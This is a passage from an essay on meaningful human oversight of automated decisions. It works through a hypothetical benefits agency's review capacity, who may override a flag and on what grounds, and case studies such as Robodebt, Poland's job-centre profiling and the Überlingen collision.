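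Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret all this clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic cases. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article for Jotwell, thinks the last complication may be the most significant, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to whoever makes the final one.

The early stage can have this influence without rejecting anyone. *Explaining algorithms and automation* (Public Law Project, 2019) cites an inspection of British visa processing and points out that an automated first stage may determine which official assesses a case. Every applicant then gets a human decision, but the software has influenced its quality. The benefits agency would create the same problem if its model sent "simple" files to trainees who had five minutes for each.

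British employers do much the same as the employer with 1,000 applications. The ICO studied more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools and published its findings in 2026. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's case study, a manager trained to review everyone concentrates on the candidates marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button.

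The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. Those answers could be honest even if nobody reviews the rejected applicants, because an employer that reads only its shortlist is still checking outputs.

The ICO lets employers either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that some decisions are solely automated and provide the legal safeguards, including human intervention on request. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,000 applications would take the manager about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and the tool would have saved no reading time. Under the second option, if one in twenty of the 900 asked for a review, the manager would spend seven and a half hours reading 45 more applications.

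The second option is much cheaper, but it works only while posts are still open. The employer might fill all ten within the month it is normally allowed for a response. A reviewer who then agreed that the tool had been wrong could only apologise to the applicant. For a request to change the outcome, the employer would have to tell the 900 promptly and keep at least some of the posts open until it had answered them.

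### The review window

The time between notice and effect must exceed the time that review takes. For a batch of cases that arrives all at once, this gives a simple condition:

cases ≤ reviewers × cases per reviewer per day × days before the effect

The benefits agency's window is too short for its caseworkers to open all 2,000 files. At 150 files a day, they would leave 500 unopened. Opening every file takes about 13.3 working days (2,000 ÷ 150), so the window must be at least 14 working days.

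Fourteen days is a minimum for two reasons. First, the agency must be able to finish each month's flags before the next batch arrives. Its staff can manage 2,000 flags, but if the model flagged 3,300 a month, they could review only 3,000 and would carry over 300 unread files each time. After a year, they would have a backlog of 3,600 files, or 24 days' work, to clear before opening a new one, so any fixed window would eventually be too short.

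The second is that some reviews depend on other people. The man with two wages needs a working week to get his employer's letter. If a caseworker opens his file on day nine and insists on the letter, the review ends on day fourteen, though she spends only half an hour on it. If she opened the file on the last day of the 14-day window, the review would run five days past the deadline. The agency could extend the window for everyone, but letting caseworkers pause the countdown in a single case would be simpler.

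The agency has several ways to close the gap of 500 files, and they impose different costs.

To review all 2,000 flagged files in ten days, the agency needs 14 caseworkers, four more than it has. But 14 people could review 4,200 files in a month, so they would have nothing to do for about half their time. Borrowing four colleagues for the first ten days of each month makes more sense than hiring them. The agency could also finish in ten days by demanding 20 files a day from each existing caseworker, but this would cut a half-hour review to about 22 minutes. Under that kind of pressure, caseworkers can easily start signing off on files without properly reviewing them.

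The manager could also raise the model's threshold until it produced only 1,500 flags, so that staff could read them all. If half of the 500 dropped flags were right, 250 people would be spared a mistaken letter, and 250 overpayments would continue unnoticed. It would be better to remove flags with a known innocent cause, such as an early payday, before cutting the rest by score.

Moving the suspension from day ten to day fourteen needs no new staff. For four more days, though, the agency would keep paying people who really had been overpaid, and if the monthly payday fell within those days, each of them would get another full payment. The schedule also leaves little room for absences. If two caseworkers were ill throughout, the other eight would review 1,680 files in 14 days, and 320 people would again lose their payment before anyone had reviewed their file.

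Finally, the agency could change the default and keep paying until a caseworker confirms the overpayment. This is the only remedy that doesn't depend on forecasting workload or sickness. Whenever the agency falls behind, the delay costs it money, which gives managers a reason to keep the queue short. Delay can also hurt claimants, because someone overpaid for three months instead of one has a larger debt to repay. For payments that people live on, continued payment still seems the best choice, with the 14 days kept as a target for staff.

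Continuing payment until a person has reviewed the case would not suit every system. If a bank let a suspected fraudulent transfer go through before someone checked it, the money would often be lost for good. People applying for a loan or a job don't yet have anything to keep during a review, so there is no equivalent for them.

### Before the effect, after it, or in batches

A reviewer will miss some errors even in a well-chosen window, so most organisations will want more than one kind of check. The main options differ in what they can undo, how long people wait and who has to start them.

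| | Review before the effect | Appeal after the effect | Check on a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can prevent harm that nobody could undo later | Can restore money or status, but not a lost home or a filled job | Can prevent harm only if it comes before the effect and someone can halt the batch |
| Delay | Every flagged case waits for a reviewer | The decision takes effect at once, and the affected person waits for a correction | A sample takes little time, but the whole batch waits if staff check it first |
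| Who must start it | The organisation, for every case | The affected person | The organisation, on a schedule or after a warning |

Appeals cost the organisation little partly because many people never make one. Suppose that 100 of the 500 unread suspensions were mistakes and 30 of those claimants appealed. Even if the appeals officer got every case right, 70 people would remain wrongly suspended, and the agency's figures would still make the appeals system look successful. People are also less likely to appeal if they can't recognise an error. The man with two wages knows when his employer paid him, but an applicant whom a tool ranked 640th cannot know where a fair reading would have placed her.

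Human review before a decision takes effect is most valuable when a mistake would do lasting damage or the affected person is unlikely to notice it. When errors are obvious and easy to reverse, as when software charges a customer twice, a quick appeal may be enough. A benefits suspension falls between these cases because the agency can repay the money later but cannot undo an eviction caused by the missed rent.

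Batch checks can reach people whom the other two miss, if they are done early. Before the letters go out, the ten caseworkers could spend one day reading a random 150 of the 2,000 files. If six of those had been flagged because wages were paid early, there would probably be about 80 such cases in the whole batch. The manager could then search the pay dates and withdraw all those flags at once, including those in files that nobody would have opened by day ten. If the caseworkers read the same sample on day eleven, they could only list the people to repay.

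But a search on pay dates would never find the woman who really was overpaid and who is in hospital, about to lose her home. Her flag is correct, and her wage records don't distinguish her from other people who were overpaid. Somebody has to open her file, or answer when she phones, while the payment can still be saved.

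## Who holds the power to override, and what makes it usable?

Suppose a caseworker opens the hospital patient's file on day six. Whether she can save the payment depends on four things that the word "authority" can cover: permission, technical means, duty and protection. She has permission if the agency treats her override as valid and has not forbidden it. This combines the legal power to override with the freedom to use it, which Hohfeld treated separately. The technical means might be a button that cancels the suspension. She may also have a duty to override when the grounds are met, and protection from penalty if a reasonable override turns out to be mistaken.

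Each of these can exist without the others. The agency's handbook might permit a caseworker to postpone a suspension for hardship, while the software only lets her mark the claimant as overpaid or not. A temporary clerk with a borrowed login has the means to clear a flag but not the permission. A job description can make a caseworker responsible for accurate suspensions when only her team leader can change one, so she has a duty she cannot carry out. A whistle-blowing policy might protect anyone who reports a bad flag, but reporting it does not cancel the suspension.

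The EDPS lists several of these gaps among organisations' false assumptions about human oversight. Operators may not know whether they are expected, or even allowed, to challenge an output. Others have permission but have no usable way to do it. Boeing 737 MAX pilots were in command of their aircraft, but poor training and information left them struggling to override software that pushed the nose down, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Operators may also hold back because they fear the consequences if the system proves right.

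That fear can be rational. Suppose a caseworker is 90% sure that each of 50 flags is wrong. If she clears them all, about five people will keep money they should have lost, and those mistakes will be recorded under her name. If she clears none, about 45 people will wrongly lose their payments, but the record will show only that she agreed with the model.

### Poland's job centres

Polish job centres worked under similar incentives between 2014 and 2019, when they used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The system scored 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest entered by a counsellor during an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most employment programmes.

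Counsellors could change the profile the computer produced. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. But counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170.

The counsellors were allowed to change a profile and the software let them do it, but they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it registered every change. They also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

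The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The article it cites, AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, does not mention prohibitions but reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

A low override rate would be harmless if the system were nearly always right, but the job centres did not seem to think it was. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The override rate also understates counsellors' influence on the results. The list of obstacles to finding work left out homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

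*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Logging therefore discouraged the overrides that someone could have checked, while the workarounds left no trace. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal their profile.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on these counsellors under policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. If that is right, training counsellors to think more critically would have left most of the obstacles in place. The government abolished the system because Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use.

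### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, an account by the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC). The scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with averaged figures from the tax office. Averaging misleads when income is uneven. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights without work.

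Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), an officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If the recipient could not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply detailed payment records. Under Robodebt, the department removed the steps at which an officer would have noticed the error, and it could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

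In the EDPS's view, staff could still, in theory, override the automated debts and had the understanding to do so, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. One worker told the Royal Commission that managers ranked compliance officers on a spreadsheet by the calls they made and the debts they raised. SBS reports that a later official inquiry found employees had felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating.

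Some public servants still raised concerns. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, questioned robodebt's averaging with her supervisor and the help desk in early 2016. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor and other public servants told the royal commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

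Taylor objected to the method rather than to any one debt, so even a well-protected power to override would not have addressed the objection. Staff who find the same error in file after file need a way to reach someone who can change the method, and that person should be required to answer them.

### The exam advisory group

Ofqual's external advisory group did not have permission to change how the regulator applied its school grading algorithm in 2020. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the model. According to the EDPS, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, so outside statisticians would have had no vote and would not have been free to warn the public.

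Ofqual and ministers had the power to change the grades, but they used it only after the grades were published. Four days after A-level students received their results, the government let them use their teachers' predicted grade wherever it was higher. By then some had lost university places. Nobody knows whether the advisory group would have blocked the algorithm if it could. But Ofqual could at least have agreed to answer the group's objections in writing before it released any grades, which would have brought the dispute to the people with power while they could still prevent the harm.

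### Moral crumple zones

After a failure, the person closest to the controls often takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator "protects the integrity of the technological system", in Elish's words, which the EDPS quotes.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's design did too little to detect or prevent such distraction. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

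She was at fault, so her case only partly fits the pattern of people being blamed for what they could not control. She had permission to brake, the means to do it and a clear duty to do so. But people find it hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work, and the company had chosen to rely on one person's attention.

This makes naming an actor riskier than it looks. If the benefits agency names its caseworkers as the people who may override, any inquiry into wrongful suspensions will start with them, even when the suspensions came from the 500 files they had no time to open. The agency can reduce that risk by also naming who is responsible for the conditions of review. The manager would answer for the number of flags and the length of the window, and a caseworker only for the files she opened. The EDPS similarly recommends that investigations examine the procedures and the burden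 of alerts, and not only why the operator did not step in.

### Choosing the actor

The agency could give the power to override to any of four people.

| Candidate | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line worker | Reads the file and can speak to the claimant before the suspension | Has little time, and depends on managers who may dislike overrides |
| Supervisor | Sees many workers' files and can settle disagreements between them | Knows each case second-hand and answers for the same targets |
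| Independent reviewer | Has no stake in the agency's targets | Usually comes in late, and may only be able to advise |
| Affected person | Knows the facts and has the strongest motive to act | Has an interest in the result, and may be too ill or uninformed to respond |

The front-line worker seems the best choice for an override before day ten, because nobody else at the agency is likely to read the bank statement in time. A supervisor can more easily notice when two caseworkers treat the same evidence differently. An independent reviewer suits appeals, where distance from the agency matters more than speed.

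Organisations rarely consider the affected person for any of these powers. A presentation from the Irish research institute NERI (2026) observes that the "human" in human oversight is largely the deployer, the operator or a professional, rather than the citizen the decision affects. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency design its processes with an emphasis on the people they are meant to serve, but that would not in itself give those people any of these powers.

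Few people would let claimants clear their own flags, but the agency could let them pause a suspension by objecting within the ten days. Payments would then continue until a caseworker had read the file. The man with two wages could phone on day four and keep receiving payments even if his file were among the 500.

People who really were overpaid would object too. Poland's ministry worried so much about dishonest answers that it advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the people they were assessing. AlgorithmWatch reports that some people gamed the results after campaigners published the scoring rules. Claimants would gain less from a pause than from a better score, because a pause delays a suspension without reducing the debt. But if all 2,000 claimants objected, continued payment would in effect become the agency's default. The woman in hospital might not be able to phone, so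 the agency would still need caseworkers who could act without a request.

### More than one overseer

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) starts from the assumption that no overseer is reliable enough to work unchecked. Overseers may lack competence, for example by trusting a computer too much or by rejecting its advice when it is more accurate than they are. They may also have the wrong incentives. A reviewer may be bored or short of time, and an auditor may be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired again.

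Laux borrows a remedy from democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all assume that officials may fail, and citizens have better reason to trust a government that has them. Laux derives six principles for human oversight, which would apply to the benefits agency roughly as follows:

- **Justification:** the agency shows, ideally with tests, that its caseworkers catch wrong flags.
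- **Periodical mandates:** outside auditors rotate, so that none comes to depend on the agency's goodwill.
- **Collective decisions:** more than one person decides the cases where an error would do most harm.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single body sets the model's threshold, hears the appeals and audits the results.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can appeal or go to court when oversight fails.
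- **Transparency:** the agency publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs.

The principles can conflict. Rotation keeps auditors independent but may remove them just as they learn the system. Laux expects that all the principles that apply to a given overseer will improve the overseer's incentives, but is less sure of their effect on competence.

The most direct way to avoid relying on one overseer is to have several people decide together. A jury of twelve is harder to corrupt than a single juror, and in a varied group individual biases may cancel out. Two people gain little accuracy from pooling their judgements, so Laux suggests that the EU's two-person check on biometric matches would need a third person if its aim were accuracy. Group members can also copy or amplify one another's mistakes. The EDPS therefore describes a version of the "four-eyes" check in which two operators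 judge the same case without seeing each other's answers.

The benefits agency could not have all 2,000 files read twice, because that would take 4,000 reviews a month and its caseworkers can manage 3,000. It could reserve second readings for suspensions that would remove a household's only income.

Laux's approach is also in tension with protecting overseers from penalty. Laux raises the possibility of making them liable for intent or negligence, and distrust naturally leads to close monitoring. Polish counsellors who were closely monitored responded by leaving the computer's answer alone or quietly influencing it, probably because they had to give a reason only when they disagreed. An agency could avoid this by checking a sample of accepted flags as carefully as cleared ones, and by having someone outside the caseworkers' line of management do the checking. This would still catch a caseworker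 who cleared or accepted 150 files without reading them.

Green (2022) would move the burden further from individuals. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and a democratic body would have to approve both. The benefits agency would have trouble showing that its oversight works, because its caseworkers cannot read every flagged file in time.

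### When two authorities disagree

When several people have the power to override a decision, they can issue opposite orders. A caseworker might clear a flag in the morning and the fraud team might restore it in the afternoon. Conflicting orders proved dangerous in aviation on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany.

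The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. TCAS units on converging aircraft coordinate their instructions, so the Boeing's unit had issued an instruction to descend, which its pilots obeyed. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

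The controller had permission to direct the aircraft and a duty to keep them apart. But he was working alone at two stations, technicians had put the main radar system in a reduced mode, and the phone lines were out of service. German investigators found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's manual treated TCAS as an aid and a controller's instructions as the more important protection. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001.

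In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of such an order must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller loses responsibility for keeping the affected aircraft apart, as well as the power to redirect the aircraft following the order.

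This rule gives a machine priority over a person on the ground, contrary to the usual assumption that a human should make the final decision. It does so because TCAS has more recent information than the controller in the final seconds, and because its orders work only if both crews obey them. Manufacturers have made different choices for other parts of flying. Laux notes that Airbus let automated systems override some pilot inputs, while Boeing let pilots override the automation.

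At the benefits agency, nobody has to decide in seconds, and the caseworker usually has better information because she has seen the bank statement. A sensible priority rule would let her clearance stand until an appeals officer had heard from both her and the fraud team. The agency could choose a different rule, but its staff need to know the rule before a disagreement arises.

### Giving the power to everyone

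Some industries give every employee and contractor "stop-work authority", the power to halt a job if they see serious danger, instead of reserving that power for one actor. US rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work when the danger is imminent. The rules also make this authority usable by requiring anyone told to stop to comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and that decision must be documented.

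Evidence suggests that people often don't use the power to stop work. Crew on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority under company policy when the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. Hours earlier, staff had puzzled over the results of a pressure test on the well, but the work went ahead. The US national commission on the disaster reported that in a survey on the rig a few weeks before the explosion, 46% of crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. In a wider survey of more than 2,600 workers, which the safety consultancy RAD Group published in 2011, respondents said they intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw, and they may well have overstated that.

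Toyota's assembly lines are a more encouraging, though loose, comparison. A worker who spots a fault pulls a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops only if the two cannot fix the fault in time. Pulling the cord is a routine request for help, so the worker risks little by doing it. Halting a drilling job, by contrast, is expensive and conspicuous, and implies that colleagues have made a mistake.

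The benefits agency could copy the more limited version by letting anyone who deals with claimants, including the clerk who answers the phone, pause one suspension for five working days and pass the file to a caseworker. The clerk would not need to judge whether the hospital patient was overpaid, and could not cancel her debt. If the caseworker disagreed with the pause, the agency would have lost a few days.

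## On what grounds should a decision be overridden?

A clerk can pause a suspension without judging the claim, but the caseworker who takes over the file needs grounds to cancel the suspension. At the benefits agency, those grounds could be of five kinds, each requiring different evidence.

| Ground | Example at the agency | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | An employer's payroll software reported the same wages twice | A payslip or bank statement that contradicts the record |
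| Case outside the system's intended use | The provider built the model for employees, and the claimant is a self-employed fisherman | The provider's description of the intended use, and a fact that puts the claimant outside it |
| Legal exception | A tribunal awarded back pay, which the benefit rules disregard | The legal rule, and proof that it covers this payment |
| Relevant fact the system lacks | An employer paid early because of a public holiday | The fact, and a reason to think it changes the result |
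| Disagreement with the system's weighing of the facts | A caseworker thinks the model makes too much of one late form | A record showing that caseworkers judge such cases better than the model does |

Factual errors cause the least argument, because two people looking at the same payslip will usually agree on what it shows. When a case falls outside the intended use, the caseworker only has to show that there is no good reason to rely on the output, not that the output is wrong. London's police created the Gangs Matrix, a database that scores people thought to be at risk of involvement in gang violence, to help prevent that violence. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, note allegations that it has also served as evidence in prosecutions. An official who uses an output for an unintended purpose may be relying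 on an irrelevant consideration, which can make the decision unlawful, as the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales explained in *AI and Public Law* (2025).

Legal exceptions are easy to miss. Yeung and Harkens argue that people who build tools for public bodies conventionally treat legal duties as irrelevant "noise". An accurate prediction can therefore leave the legal question unanswered. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool called HART to sort people they had arrested into high, moderate and low risk of offending. Only those at moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme that spared them prosecution, but a custody officer also had to be satisfied that there was enough evidence to charge them. Without that evidence, the officer had to keep the person out of the programme even if the risk score was accurate.

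### Meehl's broken leg

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a missing fact. A sociologist's formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, and sensibly abandons the formula. It left out broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the sociologist's data had one.

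Meehl generally preferred formulas to clinicians' judgement, and his example justifies an override only in narrow circumstances. A doctor can confirm the fracture, and hardly anyone goes to the cinema on the day they break a leg, so the sociologist doesn't have to weigh the leg against the professor's age or love of films. The early wage is a similar fact, because the caseworker can see from the date on the bank statement that there was no overpayment.

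A caseworker who thinks a claimant "sounded honest on the phone" also has information that the model lacks. But a colleague can't check it, and nobody at the agency knows how often people who sound honest turn out to have been overpaid. An override on that basis is more like a disagreement about how to weigh the evidence than a broken-leg case.

Disagreement about how to weigh the evidence is the most contested ground for an override because the caseworker brings no new fact. She and the model have the same late form and wage records, but she thinks they support the opposite decision. The model at least weighs them the same way each time. Whether reviewers do better than models is an empirical question, and one caseworker's confidence about one file is not enough evidence to settle it. A reviewer of her decision would also have little to check beyond whether he shared her impression.

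However, some weighing calls for judgement rather than prediction. The law may require an official to decide whether a person is "of good character", or whether hardship is serious enough to delay a recovery. Sales doubted in 2025 that AI was well suited to such judgements. Better models may remove that doubt, but the legislature would still have given the judgement to an official. The agency could reasonably let caseworkers override the model on how much hardship is too much. It could ask those who disagree with the model about how well a late form predicts overpayment to raise it with the manager, who can test the claim on past cases.

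### Individual justice and consistency

People who want human judgement in automated decisions often assume that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A model generalises from previous cases by design. Adding public holiday dates would improve its generalisations, but the model would still treat the man with two wages as a member of a class.

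Consistency supports the opposite conclusion. A man who loses his payment on the same evidence that saved someone else's has a fair complaint, even if each caseworker considered the file carefully. Binns treats consistency and non-discrimination as separate dimensions of justice that must fit alongside individual justice. He also warns that applying human judgement unevenly can create inequity. At the agency, a claimant who phones and explains himself well may get individual justice, while another with an equally good case gets the model's answer.

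For broken-leg facts, the agency can largely avoid the conflict by treating an override as a precedent and clearing every flag with the same cause, including flags on people who never phoned. This works less well for the woman in hospital, whose caseworker has to consider how ill she is, whether anyone can help with the rent and how soon she might recover. A rule for cases like hers would either be very long or omit something that mattered.

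### The rule against fettering discretion

English administrative law falls between these two demands. When a statute gives an official discretion, meaning a choice about what to do, the official may adopt a policy for ordinary cases but must remain willing to consider exceptions. An official who refuses to consider any "fetters" the discretion and acts unlawfully.

The leading case concerned government grants for industrial equipment. The Board of Trade had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each cost only about £20, so the board refused a grant. The company lost in court because the board had carefully considered its arguments. The rule requires officials to listen to anyone "with something new to say", but they do not have to agree.

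The Court of Appeal applied the rule in November 2025, in *Hippolyte, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*. The Home Office had refused a woman permanent residence under a scheme for people who had lived in the UK continuously since childhood, because she had been away between 2003 and 2006. Her lawyers asked for an exception. Officials replied that discretion was not appropriate "as mandatory requirements have not been met". The court held that this was a failure to exercise discretion. It also rejected the government's argument that she had used the wrong form. A department may have a policy on how people should apply, but that policy cannot be rigid either.

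The same reasoning would apply to the employer's letter if the law said that the benefits agency "may" suspend a payment. The agency could make a letter the usual proof of an early wage, but a caseworker could not refuse to look at a bank statement because the handbook mentioned only letters. Any list of grounds for an override would need a final entry for unforeseen facts. If the law said "must" instead, the agency would have no discretion, and the caseworker could ask only whether the legal conditions for a suspension were met.

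Sales suggests that in some discretionary decisions the rule may limit AI to assisting an official, for instance by raising "red flags" for the official to consider. He quotes an older judgment that forbids authorities to "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". But he points out that courts have become more favourable to policies, and that people sometimes have a right to a decision under the policy the state has adopted. An official who wants to depart from a policy that favours someone may have to hear from that person first. A caseworker would rarely need to do this before clearing a flag, but probably would before suspending a payment that the model had let through.

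### How sure must the caseworker be?

Neither individual justice nor the fettering rule settles how strong the evidence must be. One way to set a standard is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let S be the harm from a wrongful suspension, M the harm from a missed overpayment, and p the probability, after the caseworker has read the file, that the flag is wrong.

If she lets the flag stand, the expected cost is p × S, because the suspension does harm only if the flag is wrong. If she overrides it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × M, because the agency loses money only if the flag was right. Overriding is cheaper when p × S > (1 − p) × M, which rearranges to:

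p > M/(S + M)

Suppose the agency decides that a wrongful suspension is five times as bad as a missed overpayment, so that S = 5 and M = 1. The threshold is then 1/6, so a caseworker should clear a flag whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 17%, even if it is probably right. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 1/2. The head of the agency or the legislature should set S and M, because the choice is political and caseworkers who chose their own values would apply different standards of proof.

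On these numbers, the bank statement is more than enough evidence to override the suspension. If it makes the caseworker 90% sure that the flag is wrong, overriding now has an expected loss of 0.1, against 4.5 for letting the suspension go ahead. Waiting for the employer's letter could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.1, so her colleague who insisted on a letter was asking for far too much.

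### When doubt is good evidence

Caseworkers seldom estimate a probability. More often they either doubt a flag or don't, and how likely a doubted flag is to be wrong depends on the share of all flags that are wrong. Suppose the agency now has time to review all 2,000 flags, and its caseworkers doubt 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones.

In a bad month, 600 of the flags are wrong and 1,400 are right. The caseworkers doubt 360 of the wrong flags and 140 of the right ones. If they override every flag they doubt, they change 500 cases, 72% of them correctly. Without overrides, the 600 wrongful suspensions would cost 3,000. With overrides, 240 wrongful suspensions remain, costing 1,200, and the agency misses 140 overpayments, costing another 140, for a total of 1,340.

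In a good month, only 20 flags are wrong. Equally skilled caseworkers doubt 12 of these and 198 correct flags, so they change 210 cases, only about 6% of them correctly. The total cost rises from 100 to 238. Nearly all the flags are now correct, so mistakenly doubting 10% of the correct ones leads to many mistaken overrides.

A caseworker is six times as likely to doubt a wrong flag as a right one, so her doubt multiplies the odds that the flag is wrong by six. The threshold of 1/6 corresponds to odds of 1 to 5, so doubt can raise the chance that a flag is wrong above the threshold only if the odds beforehand were higher than 1 to 30. The break-even point is therefore 1 wrong flag in 31, or about 65 of the 2,000. Below that rate, a caseworker should need stronger evidence than doubt, such as a bank statement.

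There is an upper limit too. If more than about 31% of flags are wrong, even a flag that nobody doubts has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong, and the agency would do better to cancel them all. The bad month came close to that limit. Cancelling all 2,000 flags would have cost 1,400, only 60 more than the cost after the caseworkers' month of careful reading. At such error rates the agency should consider a stop.

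To use these thresholds, the agency has to know roughly how many flags are wrong. It can't learn this by counting overrides, because its caseworkers override some correct flags and accept some wrong ones. It would need to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flags, including ones that nobody had doubted.

The calculation also counts no harm from a correct suspension, so it would never postpone one for the woman in hospital. It treats illegality as one more harm to weigh, but a caseworker who finds that the law forbids a suspension has to cancel it whatever the result of the calculation. It leaves out the time spent on review, although reading 2,000 files takes about 1,000 hours, and in the good month the agency would spend those hours making its results worse. It also leaves out dignity. Sales values the experience of "being listened to by a fellow human being", which a claimant may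 want even when the answer stays the same. The threshold is best used only to decide how much evidence of a mistake is enough.

### Cases the system hands over

Instead of waiting for a caseworker to have doubts, the software could pass uncertain cases to her. In selective prediction, which researchers have studied since at least 1970, a model gives each answer a confidence score c and acts alone only when c reaches a cut-off t. Two quantities describe the result:

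coverage = P(c ≥ t)

selective risk = P(the answer is wrong, given that c ≥ t)

Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising t usually lowers both. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that accuracy on the kept cases means little without coverage, since a model can score well by keeping only the easiest ones.

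The costs of mistakes determine which cases count as uncertain. At the agency, a flag with a 50% chance of being wrong is well above the threshold of 1/6, so the software could simply drop it. Suppose a review costs 0.25 on the scale where a missed overpayment costs 1, and that reviewers are always right. Automatic suspension then has a higher expected cost than a review when the chance of error is above 5%, and automatically dropping the flag has a higher expected cost when that chance is below 75%. The software should therefore send reviewers every flag with a chance of error between 5% and 75%. The range would be narrower if reviewers sometimes made mistakes.

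Sending some cases to review can greatly reduce the number of errors accepted automatically. The software in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) was right 71.5% of the time when it answered every case. When a checking layer sent 27.7% of cases to review, accuracy on the rest rose to 84.4%, and the number of wrong answers accepted automatically fell from about 1,425 to 564. The other 861 errors were among the cases sent to review and made up roughly three in five of them. Checking these cases is a good use of a reviewer's time, but the study did not test whether clinicians would correct the errors.

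A handover helps only if the recipient does better on the cases handed over. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) examined what happened when a small language model passed its least confident answers to a larger one. Of 1,218 test prompts, the larger model got 37 right that the small one got wrong, but got 100 wrong that the small one got right. Even a perfect rule for choosing what to pass on could therefore have raised accuracy by only three percentage points. For one variant of the small model, passing on a tenth of the answers lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. Handing cases to a tired caseworker could lower accuracy in the same way. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a company can safely deploy an AI agent, accordingly includes the results of human review in its assessment of the whole system.

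In learning to defer, a model is trained to hand an expert the cases where the expert is likely to do better, which may not be the ones where the model's own confidence is lowest. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), standard versions assume that the expert's accuracy is known. The benefits agency would so have to measure how accurately its caseworkers handle early wages, self-employment and back pay, and again when staff changed.

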